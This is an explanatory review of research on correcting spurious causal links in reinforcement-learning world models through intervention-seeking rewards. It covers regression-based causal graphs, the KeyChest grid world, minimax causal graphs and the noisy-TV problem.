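# Sergei Volodin, Nevan Wichers and Jeremy Nixon on correcting false causes in learned world models through interventions

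## How an agent's model of its world comes to contain false causes

In 2020 Sergei Volodin, Nevan Wichers and Jeremy Nixon, then at Google, published a paper on artificial agents that mistake correlation for cause when learning a model of their environment. They proposed rewarding such an agent for creating situations that its current model predicts badly, then refitting the model on the new data.

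The setting is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. *CauseOccam* (2021), the master's thesis in which Volodin continued the project, describes the usual setup. An agent interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a screen, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. This continues until the environment ends the run, which is called an episode. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, and training is a search for a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. Researchers often gather the first data with a random policy, which picks every action with equal probability.

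Some agents also learn a model of the environment, a function that takes the current observation and action and predicts what comes next. Predicting raw pixels takes a lot of computation and is mostly unnecessary. Volodin's example is CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An image of it contains 720,000 values, but four variables are enough to describe the motion. The 2020 paper therefore uses features, high-level quantities that a program computes from the observation, such as health or the number of keys held. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon wrote these features by hand.

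Volodin, Wichers and Nixon wanted a causal graph of the features, a diagram whose arrows (edges) show which features at one time step determine which features at the next. They wanted this because people can read such a model, an agent can use it to learn from less data, and it should be more robust when the inputs change. In *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) call this kind of diagram a window graph. It shows only as many consecutive time steps as the delays between cause and effect require, and it describes the whole process as long as the rules stay the same over time.

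### Correlation and intervention

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon use the example of a rooster that crows shortly before sunrise every day to show how such a model goes wrong. Someone with only a record of crowings and sunrises could predict the sunrise very well from the crowing, and might draw a causal arrow from the crowing to the sunrise. The arrow would be false, because the time of day determines both. A spurious correlation is an association like this one, which holds in the collected data although neither quantity causes the other.

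A longer diary would not help, because each new morning fits the false arrow from crowing to sunrise as well as the last one did. Waking the rooster at midnight and watching the sky would show that the arrow is false. This test is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value to see what changes. The standard notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As Butler and colleagues explain, do(X = x) clamps the variable X to the value x and deletes every arrow that enters X, since X no longer depends on its usual causes. The probability of Y given that X happened to equal x can differ from the probability of Y given do(X = x). For example, the chance of a sunrise within the hour is close to one after an ordinary crow and zero after a crow provoked at midnight. By Pearl's definition, X causes Y only if changing the value to which X is clamped changes the distribution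 of Y.

An agent inside a game cannot directly overwrite the program's variables, so Volodin, Wichers and Nixon treat an intervention as a way of behaving that pushes features to values they rarely take. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) also has agents intervene while they learn a world model, on the grounds that observation alone often leaves several causal graphs possible.

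### Fitting the graph by regression

The learning method itself is simple. The authors pool the feature values from many episodes, under several policies, and regress each feature on all the features one step earlier:

fₜ = W fₜ₋₁ + b

Here fₜ is the list of feature values at step t, W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants. The weight in row i and column j is the amount by which feature i changes for each unit of feature j one step before. Writing f̂ for the predicted values, the fit looks for the W and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

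average over t of Σᵢ (fᵢ,ₜ − f̂ᵢ,ₜ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|

Squaring the error makes large misses count far more than small ones. The term with λ, a positive number that the experimenter picks, is an l1 penalty. It grows in proportion to the size of each weight, even near zero, so a weight stays away from zero only if it improves prediction enough to offset the penalty. Most weights end up at or near zero. A large weight in row i and column j becomes an edge from feature j to feature i.

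DYNOTEARS, one of the more elaborate methods that Butler and colleagues describe, also minimises squared error plus l1 penalties, but it allows longer delays and effects within a single time step. Effects within a step could form circles, so DYNOTEARS needs a further constraint to prevent them. The one-step regression doesn't need this constraint because its arrows run only from earlier to later time steps.

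The model's main restriction is that it is linear, so it adds up contributions and cannot express "only if". For example, a chest might give a reward only when the agent reaches it holding a key. Reaching the chest without a key must add nothing to the predicted reward, and neither must holding a key elsewhere, so both weights are zero and the model predicts no reward even when the agent does both. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon therefore added conjunctions to the list of features. One of them, "food and keys > 0", equals 1 when the food signal is on and the agent holds at least one key, and 0 otherwise. Adding conjunctions kept the regression simple but also put a false cause of health on the list of candidates.

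The approach builds on a test the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, which checks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the other's own past already provides. Volodin compares the losses of two predictions of feature i, the best possible one from a set of earlier features and the best possible one from the same set without feature j. If the losses are equal, j is not a cause. In practice, j is also dropped if removing it increases the loss by less than a small tolerance. In a linear model with one step of delay, the result can be read from the weights. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) treats a nonzero coefficient from one series to the next value of another as a direct Granger-causal relation.

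This test measures only prediction, and the rooster's crow passes it easily. More generally, Butler and colleagues explain that different processes can generate exactly the same probability distribution, so statistics computed from the data cannot distinguish them without further assumptions. Predictive causes are real causes under certain conditions. For instance, Granger's method assumes that no unrecorded process drives two of the recorded ones.

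Volodin concedes the point in his thesis, but defends the method by noting that in reinforcement learning actions do cause observations to change. This is a good defence of arrows that begin at an action, but it does little to justify an arrow from one feature to another, such as from keys to health, when the agent's behaviour influences both features.

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon argue in their 2020 paper that a cleverer learner would do no better on the same data. If the data suggest a relationship, a method has to use it, or it will be wrong in the cases where the relationship is causal. This argument is a little too strong, because Butler and colleagues describe methods, such as LPCMCI, that allow for unrecorded common causes and can mark a link as the product of one. Such a method might avoid drawing a false arrow, but it would not identify the common cause or supply observations of situations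 that the agent had never been in.

### The KeyChest environment

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon ran their experiments in a grid world that Volodin's thesis calls KeyChest. The agent moves around a small board that holds food, keys, chests and a button. Its health falls at every step, and the episode ends when health reaches zero. Collecting food raises health and removes the food from the board. The agent can pick up keys, and opening a chest uses up one key and yields a reward. The button switches a lamp on and off and brings no reward. A successful policy has to keep the agent fed while it carries keys to chests, and an agent that only maximizes reward has no reason to learn what the button does.

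These rules fix the correct graph. For the four features that matter most in the experiments it comes to this:

| Feature | What determines it, one step earlier |
|---|---|
| Health | Health; food collected |
| Keys held | Keys held; picking up a key; opening a chest |
| Reward | Reaching a chest while holding a key |
| Lamp | Lamp; pressing the button |

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon designed KeyChest so that every change takes effect one time step late, which means causes always come before their effects in the record. When cause and effect fall into the same step, as Butler and colleagues point out, an algorithm can get the direction of causation wrong. The delay removes that problem, but an algorithm must still distinguish the earlier features that are real causes from those that merely accompany the causes.

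The difficulty depends on the map. Map A is a 5×5 board with randomly placed items, so an accidental association in one layout disappears in the next. Map B is fixed, and the agent must collect the key before it can get the food. Map C is a 10×10 board, also with random placement, except that the food is close to the key and the chest is far away. An agent that reaches the food on map C has usually picked up the key and has seldom reached the chest, where it would have given up the key. On maps B and C, the agent therefore nearly always has a key when it eats the food.

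Volodin, Wichers and Nixon also added noise. On every map, with some probability, a cell shows food where there is none, so the food signal is sometimes on when the agent eats nothing and its health does not rise. Without this noise, the food signal would predict health at least as well as any other feature, but the noise makes it unreliable enough that another feature can predict health better.

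### Why holding a key looks like a cause of health

Suppose the learner has a record of 1,000 steps from a map like C. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover only whether health rises at the next step.

| One step earlier | Steps | Health rises |
|---|---|---|
| Food signal on, key held | 100 | 90 |
| Food signal on, no key | 60 | 2 |
| Food signal off | 840 | 0 |

The signal is on in 160 steps and false in 68 of them. Most of the false signals come while the agent has no key, because false food can appear at any time, while almost all real meals come after the agent gets the key. Not having the key is therefore good evidence that the food is not there.

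If a rise in health counts as 1 and no rise as 0, and the small l1 penalty is ignored, a model that uses only the food signal does best by predicting 92/160, or 0.575, whenever the signal is on. Its total squared error is 39.1. A model that uses only the feature "food and keys > 0" predicts 0.9 when it is on and almost 0 otherwise, for a total squared error of 11.0. A regression given both features puts a weight of about 0.87 on the conjunction and about 0.03 on the plain food signal. Only the larger weight becomes an edge, and in the paper's drawing of the faulty graph, the arrow into health comes from the keys.

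This result is correct by Granger's criterion, because keys do help to predict health in these data. The record leaves out the common cause, which is the route that takes the agent past the key and then to the food. The error would show only when the agent used the model to make a decision. A starving agent with food beside it and no key would predict that eating does nothing, and might look for a key first.

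The example depends on noise. Without the 68 false signals, the food signal alone would predict every rise in health without error, while the conjunction would miss the two meals that the agent ate without a key. More data of the same kind would not change the weights, because ten times as many steps in the same proportions would make both errors ten times as large.

Data collected without a key would weaken the false cause. If the agent uses up its key by opening a chest and then meets 200 more food signals without a key, 180 of them real, the food signal alone has a total error of 66.5 over the enlarged record, compared with 160.9 for the conjunction. A regression with both features now gives a weight of 0.70 to the food signal and 0.20 to the conjunction, and more meals without a key would shrink the false weight further. To eat those meals, the agent must first use up its key at a chest,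 which is far away on map C.

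## When random exploration is enough and when it fails

An agent moving at random on map C will sometimes reach the distant chest, use up its key and later eat without one. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) prove that such random behaviour is enough to eventually remove the false arrow from keys to health if some graph can predict the environment perfectly. They also give two small counterexamples in which no such graph exists.

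### The realizable case

L(G, π) is the average squared prediction error of graph G on data from policy π. In the realizable case, some graph G* has L(G*, π) = 0 under every policy. Proposition 1 of the paper is that a learner fitting data from a random policy will then recover G*, provided that every other graph has a positive loss. This condition has to mean a positive loss under at least one policy, because if it meant under every policy, data from an agent that stood still would work as well as data from a random policy.

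The proof starts from the fact that a random agent could make all its random choices before the episode begins. Those choices settle what it will do in every situation, so they amount to a deterministic policy. A random policy is therefore a lottery over deterministic policies, and in episodes of limited length each of them has some chance P(π) of coming up. The loss on random data is the average over the lottery:

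L(G, random) = Σ P(π) · L(G, π), summed over all deterministic policies π

Suppose the learner returns the graph G with the lowest loss on random data. G* has zero loss there, so G must too. The terms in the sum are nonnegative and add up to zero, so each term is zero. Every P(π) is positive, so G predicts perfectly under every policy, and only G* does that.

The argument holds only if the learner always reaches the global optimum, the lowest loss that any graph attains. The regression in the paper meets this condition because squared error plus an l1 penalty has no suboptimal local minima, but a neural network is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

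In the second version of the paper, from December 2020, Volodin and colleagues extend the proof to environments where the lowest possible loss is above zero. In these environments, G* must have the lowest possible loss under each individual policy. Having the same loss under every policy is not enough, and one of the counterexamples below contains a graph that meets only that condition.

### Exploration time

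The proposition doesn't limit how long the learner may have to wait, and Volodin and colleagues concede in a footnote that a random policy might take too long in practice. For example, an agent choosing at random among four moves will hit on a required sequence of 20 moves about once in 1.1 trillion attempts.

Sometimes more recorded data solves the problem. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), a world model learned a grid world called Four Rooms from recordings of an expert. After 150 recorded runs, the model ignored the action it was given and predicted whatever the expert would most likely have done. After 300,000 runs from the same source, its predictions reflected each action almost perfectly, presumably because the additional runs included enough departures from the expert's usual route.

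*Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) reports the opposite result for a flexible robot arm that relaxes towards a rest position. A random policy draws new torques at every step, and these tend to cancel out, so the arm never travels far. With five times the exploration budget, random exploration came close to the other methods on an easier task but levelled off well below active exploration on a harder one. The researchers call this a structural limitation that more data cannot overcome. This is compatible with Proposition 1, because a long run of torques in one direction has a nonzero probability, but one far too small to matter in an experiment.

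Training for reward usually narrows the data further. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding. In their Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour. While the agent moves at random, it needs both the signal and its location to predict the reward. Once it has settled on one route to each goal, its location is enough, because it is on the green route only if it saw green. In the data, standing at the green goal then always brings a reward of +1, but under do(location = green goal) the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common method that learns only from its current policy's data. When they added ice that made the agents slip from one route to the other, the agents could no longer tell which goal was right.

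Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones prevented this failure in the maze. In another of their environments, Key2Door, random actions were not enough. The agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It cannot see whether it holds the key, so it learns to infer this from its location. A few random steps rarely take an agent to the door without the key, just as on map C they rarely take one to the food without a key.

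Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that even algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees pick up false causes when they explore too little. Such a guarantee limits how many steps an agent spends acting noticeably worse than the best policy, but an agent can often collect nearly all the reward without entering the situations that would expose a false cause.

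### Two states that look alike

In all these cases the remedy is to visit more situations. Volodin and colleagues construct counterexamples that are harder to fix, because a learner with unlimited data from one policy can still end up with a graph that fails under another.

One of them has two hidden states that produce the same observation. From the start, the agent goes to state 1 with probability p and to state 2 with probability 1 − p, and its policy determines p. State 1 leads to observation x and state 2 to observation y. The model sees only the shared observation and has to predict what follows, with a weight wₓ for x and a weight w_y for y. Its loss is

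L = p[(1 − wₓ)² + w_y²] + (1 − p)[wₓ² + (1 − w_y)²]

The loss is lowest at wₓ = p and w_y = 1 − p, where it equals 2p(1 − p), so the best model describes the policy. An experimenter whose agent turns towards state 1 in 90% of episodes will conclude that the shared observation leads to x, while one whose agent does so in 10% of episodes will conclude that it leads to y. More episodes from the same policy will not change either conclusion.

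Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same problem with an agent that enters a forest, meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability, and then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1 and hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, so always hugging averages 0.25. The model predicts reward from the agent's actions but not from which bear it met. If the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, the model learns that going to the forest and hugging brings a reward close to 1. An agent planning with this model would go to the forest rather than stay at home for a guaranteed 0.6, although even a perfect forest policy earns only 0.5 on average.

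Choosing actions without regard to the bear would remove the bias, but Rezende and colleagues point out that this takes an enormous amount of data in complex environments. Another solution is a richer model. In the example with the two look-alike states, the agent chose which state to enter, so a feature recording its previous action would make perfect prediction possible, and Proposition 1 would apply again.

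### A noisy cause and a clean correlate

The other counterexample is closer to KeyChest. At the start, the action a₂ takes the agent straight to state C. The action a₁ leads into a chain of n states, and the agent reaches state B only if it chooses a₁ in all of them. Leaving B or C brings a reward of 1. A feature f₁ marks both states, but fails to register with probability p. A second feature, f₂, is always on in C and off in B. In KeyChest terms, f₁ corresponds to the food signal, f₂ to "food and keys > 0", and B to a meal eaten without a key. One difference is that noise in KeyChest adds false food, whereas here it hides real food.

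The model predicts the reward as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂. Let q be the share of rewards that the agent collects through B. The average loss per reward is

L = q[p + (1 − p)(1 − w₁)²] + (1 − q)[(1 − p)(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + p(1 − w₂)²]

The first bracket covers state B. The model predicts w₁ there if f₁ registers and 0 if it does not, and in the latter case it makes an error of 1. The second bracket covers state C, where the prediction is w₁ + w₂ or, when f₁ fails, w₂ alone. Setting the derivative for w₂ to zero gives

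w₂ = 1 − (1 − p)w₁

Putting this into the condition for w₁ leaves q(1 − w₁) = (1 − q)p·w₁, and so

w₁ = q/(p + q − pq)

Without noise, p is 0 and the formulas give w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 for every q above zero. The learner therefore finds the right weights however rare the visits to B are, which agrees with Proposition 1.

Noise changes the result completely. Take p = 0.1 and a chain of ten states. A random agent needs eleven correct choices in a row to reach B, which has a probability of 1/2,048, while it reaches C with a probability of 1/2. The share of rewards through B is therefore 1/1,025. The best weights for this and three other policies are as follows:

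| Share of rewards through B (q) | Weight on f₁ | Weight on f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,025 (random policy) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The model looks excellent on the random policy's data, with an average loss of about 0.001, but its loss in state B alone is 0.98.

For a random policy, the formula simplifies to w₁ = 1/(1 + p·2ⁿ). It does not depend on the number of episodes, so even unlimited random data would not change the weights. They depend on how common the noise is compared with visits to B. For f₁ to get a weight of 0.99 with ten states in the chain, the noise would have to occur only about once in 100,000 times. The l1 penalty makes this worse because it removes the smaller weight first. With this loss, a λ of about 0.018 is enough to delete the arrow from f₁ and leave only the false one.

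Volodin and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to missing information, since they can construct two environments with different true graphs that both match one policy's data perfectly. That explanation holds when a policy never enters some situations or a model cannot tell two states apart. It does not quite fit the random policy here, which does visit B, because the data contain the evidence but the regression averages it away. Rezende and colleagues describe importance weighting, a standard correction that gives each observation more weight the more common it would be under another policy. Counting every visit to B 1,024 times would turn the first row of the table into the third. They also mention that this method has high variance when the two policies differ greatly. With only a handful of real visits to B, a few failures of f₁ could change the result substantially.

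### The minimax causal graph

Since different policies can favour different graphs, Volodin and colleagues need a definition of the correct graph that doesn't depend on one policy. They choose the graph whose loss is smallest under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = arg min over G of [ max over π and t of L(G, π, t) ]

Here t is the number of episodes collected. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon compare the idea to the search in physics for laws that no experiment can disprove. In practice, they try a finite series of policies and approximate the worst one by rewarding an agent for finding it.

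For the two look-alike states, the minimax answer is a weight of 1/2 on each outcome, with a loss of 1/2 under every policy. Any other pair of weights gives a higher loss for either an agent that always goes to state 1 or one that always goes to state 2. A random policy with p = 1/2 produces the same answer, so the minimax definition adds nothing here. The answer is also not very informative, since for each of those two agents, another graph would predict the outcome perfectly.

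The noisy example is a better test. Its loss is a weighted average of the two brackets, so the worst policy always goes to the state with the larger bracket. The bracket for B can't fall below p, and it equals p only when w₁ = 1. The bracket for C is then p − 2p·w₂ + w₂², which is no larger than p as long as w₂ lies between 0 and 2p. Volodin and colleagues compare only two options, relying on f₁ with a worst loss of p and relying on f₂ with a worst loss of 1, and conclude that the minimax graph relies on f₁. They do not derive the range for w₂, but it follows from their formula. At p = 0.1, a false weight of 0.2 on f₂ gives the same worst loss as no weight. To remove the false arrow, the learner has to discard weights up to 2p or add an l1 penalty with any positive λ.

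A more flexible model raises a further doubt about the minimax definition. If the conjunction of f₁ and f₂ were added as a third feature, a linear model could express "f₁ or f₂". It would be wrong only when f₁ fails in state B, so its loss would be pq, whereas f₁ alone has a loss of p under every policy. Both have a worst-case loss of p, so the minimax definition ranks them equally, even though the model that includes f₂ predicts better under every policy that ever visits C.

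The definition also depends heavily on which policies the learner has tried. If no policy so far collects more than half its rewards through B, the minimax weights are 0.91 and 0.18, the same as in an ordinary regression on data from the policy that collects the largest share of its rewards through B. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind: under mild conditions, minimizing the worst error over a set of training environments amounts to minimizing some weighted average of their errors. In their example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, although X₂ is an effect of Y. No mixture of the two environments reduces that weight to zero. But the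 weight differs between the environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues treat such a difference as the mark of a spurious correlation. Their method looks for features whose best weights are the same in every environment, which here leaves only X₁, with a weight of 1.

Arjovsky and colleagues also discuss subtracting a baseline from each environment's error, so that an environment does not count as the worst just because it is noisy. If the baseline is the lowest loss possible under each policy, the weights in the noisy example are 0.76 for f₁ and 0.32 for f₂. The correction deals with noise but makes the false weight larger.

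In the first version of their paper, from February 2020, Volodin and colleagues admit that the minimax definition might be meaningless if different policies lead to drastically different graphs. They suggest replacing the worst policy with an average over all policies, weighted by a prior that favours simple ones. This would help in the noisy example, because "always choose a₁" is a simple rule and would get far more weight than its 1 in 2,048 chance under random play. But the result is still an average, so without a penalty the weight on f₂ could not fall below p, and it would vary with the prior. In the second version, they mention keeping the k best models instead of only one. That suits a tie like the one over w₂, where the data don't favour either graph, but an agent that has to act would still need a way to choose when the models disagree.

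## Three ways to reward an agent for exposing errors, and what the experiments found

To approximate the worst policy for the current graph, Volodin and colleagues use a loop:

1. An agent acts at random and records the features.
2. The regression fits a graph to the record.
3. The program computes an intervention reward from the graph, which pays for behaviour likely to expose its errors.
4. The PPO algorithm trains the agent to collect as much of this reward as possible.
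5. The new episodes join the old ones, the regression fits a new graph to all of them, and the loop returns to step 3.

Each pass through steps 3 to 5 counts as one intervention. The reward stays fixed during a pass, even when the new episodes would already support a better graph. Volodin and colleagues note that waiting can in theory work better than updating the model immediately. A fixed reward also suits PPO, because rewards that keep changing make learning difficult, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

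The old episodes matter because a graph that fits only the latest policy may be wrong about earlier ones. Volodin and colleagues limited how many episodes were stored, trying limits between 10 and 5,000. A run on map C lasted 50,000 episodes, so even the highest limit kept only a tenth. A false link could return if recent policies restored the correlation behind it.

The three rewards, called Edge, Node and Loss, differ only in step 3.

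### Edge: testing one arrow

An arrow with a positive weight from feature i to feature j means that a high fᵢ should raise fⱼ. Edge pays the agent for the opposite combination, a high fᵢ with a low fⱼ:

R = fᵢ − fⱼ

For a negative weight, the reward is fᵢ + fⱼ. The agent learns by trial and error, using PPO, which moves affect which features.

The researcher Tom Bewley pointed out in his reading notes, *Weekly Readings #19*, that the subtraction makes sense only if both features have similar ranges. If health ran from 0 to 10 and the agent could hold at most one key, it would earn far more by lowering its health than by picking up the key. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 would solve this.

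Edge has a harder problem with the false link from keys to health. The reward is then keys minus health, so the agent does best by carrying keys and staying hungry. The false cause that the regression selects is the conjunction "food and keys > 0", which is 0 whenever the food signal is off. A hungry agent that carries a key and avoids food therefore never tests this conjunction, although its data would refute a rule that keys alone raise health.

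If the agent tests the conjunction itself, its reward is "food and keys > 0" minus health. Real meals raise health, so the agent should hold a key and wait for false food signals. In the invented record of 1,000 steps used earlier, the regression gave the conjunction a weight of 0.87 and the food signal 0.03. Suppose the agent adds 200 false signals to that record, all received while holding a key. Health now rises after only 90 of the 300 signals that come with a key. The weight on the conjunction falls to 0.27, but the weight on the food signal stays at 0.03. The test weakens the false arrow but doesn't reveal the true one, because the agent still hasn't eaten without a key.

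Testing a different arrow could work better, namely the one by which picking up a key increases the number of keys held. For that arrow, Edge rewards the agent for pick-ups minus keys held. The agent would get more reward by using each key on a chest and fetching another, and it would probably eat some meals in between.

Edge can also reward an agent for dying early. If health usually exceeds the number of keys, keys minus health is negative at almost every step, so an agent that starves sooner accumulates less negative reward. Burda and colleagues note more generally that an agent with negative rewards tries to end the episode as quickly as possible.

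To choose an arrow, Volodin and colleagues fit models to five subsets of the data and favor arrows on which the models disagree. This worked better than choosing arrows at random. Selecting without replacement, so that no arrow is repeated until all the others have been chosen, also found the true graph faster. With 20 candidate arrows and 20 interventions, uniform selection with replacement has a 36% chance of missing any given arrow.

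Disagreement may not reveal false causes, though. It measures how much a weight varies from sample to sample, and this variation shrinks with more data. If every subset comes from agents that carry a key to their meals, all five models will include the same false arrow. They would disagree only if the subsets contained different mixtures of policies, which becomes possible after the first intervention.

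### Node: setting one feature

Node pays the agent for bringing a single feature to a randomly chosen value x:

R = −|fᵢ − x| − d

Here d measures how far the averages and variances of the features have moved from those under the previous policy. It is meant to keep the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged. Volodin and colleagues also tried replacing d with the old reward, scaled down by a factor γ:

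R = −|fᵢ − x| + γR_old

They favour features whose arrows are uncertain, though for Node this worked about as well as choosing at random.

With keys as the feature and x = 0, Node sets up the right test. The agent loses a point for each step on which it holds a key but still earns something for opening chests, so it has reason to fetch keys, use them quickly and eat to keep going. Some of those meals will come when it has no key. The balance depends on γ. If the chest is 20 steps away, the agent loses 20 points by carrying a key there, so it won't pick up the key unless the scaled-down reward for the chest exceeds 20 points. With x = 1, the agent would hold on to its key and produce more of the misleading data.

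Only the version with the old reward worked. When Volodin and colleagues used d, the agent found new ways to produce the same statistics. This is easy because averages and variances describe each feature separately. An agent that holds a key on half its steps and sees food on a sixth of them has the same averages and variances whether or not the two happen at the same time.

### Loss: paying for prediction errors

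Loss doesn't require a choice of arrow or feature. It pays the squared prediction error of the current graph, added up over all features:

R = Σᵢ (fᵢ,ₜ − f̂ᵢ,ₜ)²

Of the three rewards, this one follows the minimax definition most directly. In the invented record, the faulty model predicts a rise in health of 0.90 after a food signal with a key and 0.03 after one without. The health term then pays as follows:

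| Situation | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real food, key held | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| False food, key held | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Real food, no key | 0.03 | 1 | 0.93 |
| False food, no key | 0.03 | 0 | 0.001 |

A meal without a key earns more than 90 times as much as a meal with one, so Loss leads the agent towards the evidence that the regression needs. But a false signal earns the agent nearly as much as a meal without a key if the agent has a key. If false food appeared on one step in ten, the agent could stand still with its key and earn more in 12 steps, on average, than from one meal without a key. It would also avoid the long walk to the chest.

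Refitting the graph reduces this incentive. After 200 more false signals, the predicted rise with a key is 0.30, and each false signal gives a reward of only 0.09, while a meal without a key still gives 0.93. This may be why Loss worked in KeyChest despite the noise. But the reward for noise never disappears completely. If half the signals with a key are real, the best prediction is 0.5 and every signal gives a reward of 0.25, no matter how much data the model has.

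Researchers call the general difficulty the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms in which the agent received a reward only for reaching the last one. Agents given a curiosity reward based on prediction error usually reached it, while agents without one never did. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues add that a model that is too simple or lacks relevant information can cause the same problem in a world without randomness.

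*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness, missing information or a model too limited for the task, and a failure to find the best model available. Only errors due to too little data are a useful guide to exploration. The linear model in KeyChest also makes errors because of the noise and its simplicity, and Loss rewards the agent for all of them alike.

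More recent methods try to pay only for errors that learning can remove. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) subtract an estimate of the error that will remain after training:

R = current error − estimated final error

A second network, the critic, learns this estimate alongside the world model. Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a 30×30 grid where half the cells showed fixed patterns and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the fixed cells. An agent rewarded with the raw prediction error spent its time among the random cells and so ended at 7.11, compared with 2.35 for random exploration. The agent with the critic reached 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent that knew the true noise level.

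Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward progress, measured as the previous model's expected error minus the current model's error. Their agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with competing rewards. They still describe robust exploration under such noise as an open problem.

A correction like Bhaskara and Wang's should suit KeyChest. In the table above, predictions of the food signal when the agent has a key have an average squared error of 0.09, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. Subtracting this error from the reward would leave an average reward of zero for waiting with a key, but almost all of the reward for eating without one. However, the two teams measured prediction error, the area explored and game scores, and did not check whether their models had learned the right causes.

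### Policies and do-operations

Volodin and colleagues describe running a new policy as an intervention in Pearl's sense. For Node they are more cautious and write that the agent "does its best" to execute do(fᵢ = x). Pearl's do(keys = 0) would remove the key and leave everything else in place, but an agent in KeyChest has to take the key to a chest, which also moves the agent across the map, reduces its health and earns a reward.

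Agents in general face this difficulty. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) points out that an agent's actions usually concern its own body, and none has the form "intervene on X". Lansdell suggests that agents should learn which sequences of actions amount to an intervention. In his 5×5 "escape room", an agent first watches an object bounce between three buttons, one of which opens a door. It then has ten steps to press the right button and reach the door, too few to try all three. After about 200,000 training trials, the agent usually succeeded. It had to work out its own route, so it could not have succeeded by copying the object's movements.

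An imperfect intervention is often good enough for the regression in KeyChest. The regression needs meals both with and without a key, and the agent's position or health can change too, as long as these changes don't create a new false cause. For example, if the agent always switched on the lamp before eating without a key, the lamp would start to look like a cause of health, and a later intervention would have to separate the two.

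It can be hard to tell whether an action has changed only the intended variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something that brings B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. But if an action counts as an intervention on B only when A stays the same, her prediction cannot fail, even if B actually causes A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this interpretation, no action could refute a causal model that fits the original observations.

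The term d in Node has a similar flaw. If keys really improved health, taking them away would lower the average health, and d would penalize the agent for it. The agent could avoid the penalty by eating more, which would hide the effect the experiment was supposed to reveal. A proper intervention leaves the other causal rules alone but lets the other values change. Keeping the old reward comes closer to this, because it preserves the agent's goals without holding the results constant.

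### Results on the three maps

Volodin and colleagues compared the three rewards with a random policy and with an agent trained on the environment's own reward. They scored each learned graph by the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the true graph, treating each set of weights as a vector. A score of 1 means that the weights are the same up to a common positive factor.

If the score counts only the weights to health from the food signal and from the conjunction, the faulty weights of 0.03 and 0.87 score about 0.03 against a true graph with weights of 1 and 0. After the 200 extra food signals described earlier, which came without a key and were mostly real, the weights are 0.70 and 0.20, and the score rises to 0.96. But a single false arrow in a large graph may lower the score only slightly. If a false arrow replaces one of ten correct arrows and all weights are equal, the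 score is still 0.9.

As expected, both baselines found the true graph on map A, which has random layouts. They almost never found it on maps B and C. The figures for these two maps show how many episodes each run needed, with ten runs for each setting and 0, 5 or 20 interventions, where 0 means training on the environment's reward. Runs lasted 8,000 episodes on map B and 50,000 on map C, so 20 interventions of equal length would last 400 episodes each on map B and 2,500 on map C.

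Agents trained with any of the three intervention rewards found the true graph on map B more often than the baselines did, and Loss did best. With more interventions, the median number of episodes needed fell for Loss and Edge. Volodin and colleagues show the medians only as green lines in their histograms. Bewley read the median for Loss with 20 interventions as 1,000 episodes and counted one failure in about 15 runs, although the caption gives the number of runs as ten.

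Ten runs are enough to show that interventions help, if the baselines fail almost every time and Loss fails only once. They are less useful for ranking the three rewards, because a difference such as nine successes to seven would often arise by chance. The histograms for map B also cover only the causes of health, while those for map C cover health, reward, keys and the lamp.

On map C, no run without interventions found the correct graph, and runs with more interventions did better. These results are little evidence about Edge and Node, which Volodin and colleagues did not test extensively on that map. Both had stopped finding good policies as the number of features or the complexity of the environment grew. In the first version of the paper, they write that they had expected the opposite, because they thought random exploration would rarely find the right experiment in a harder world, so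 naming the arrow or feature to test would help.

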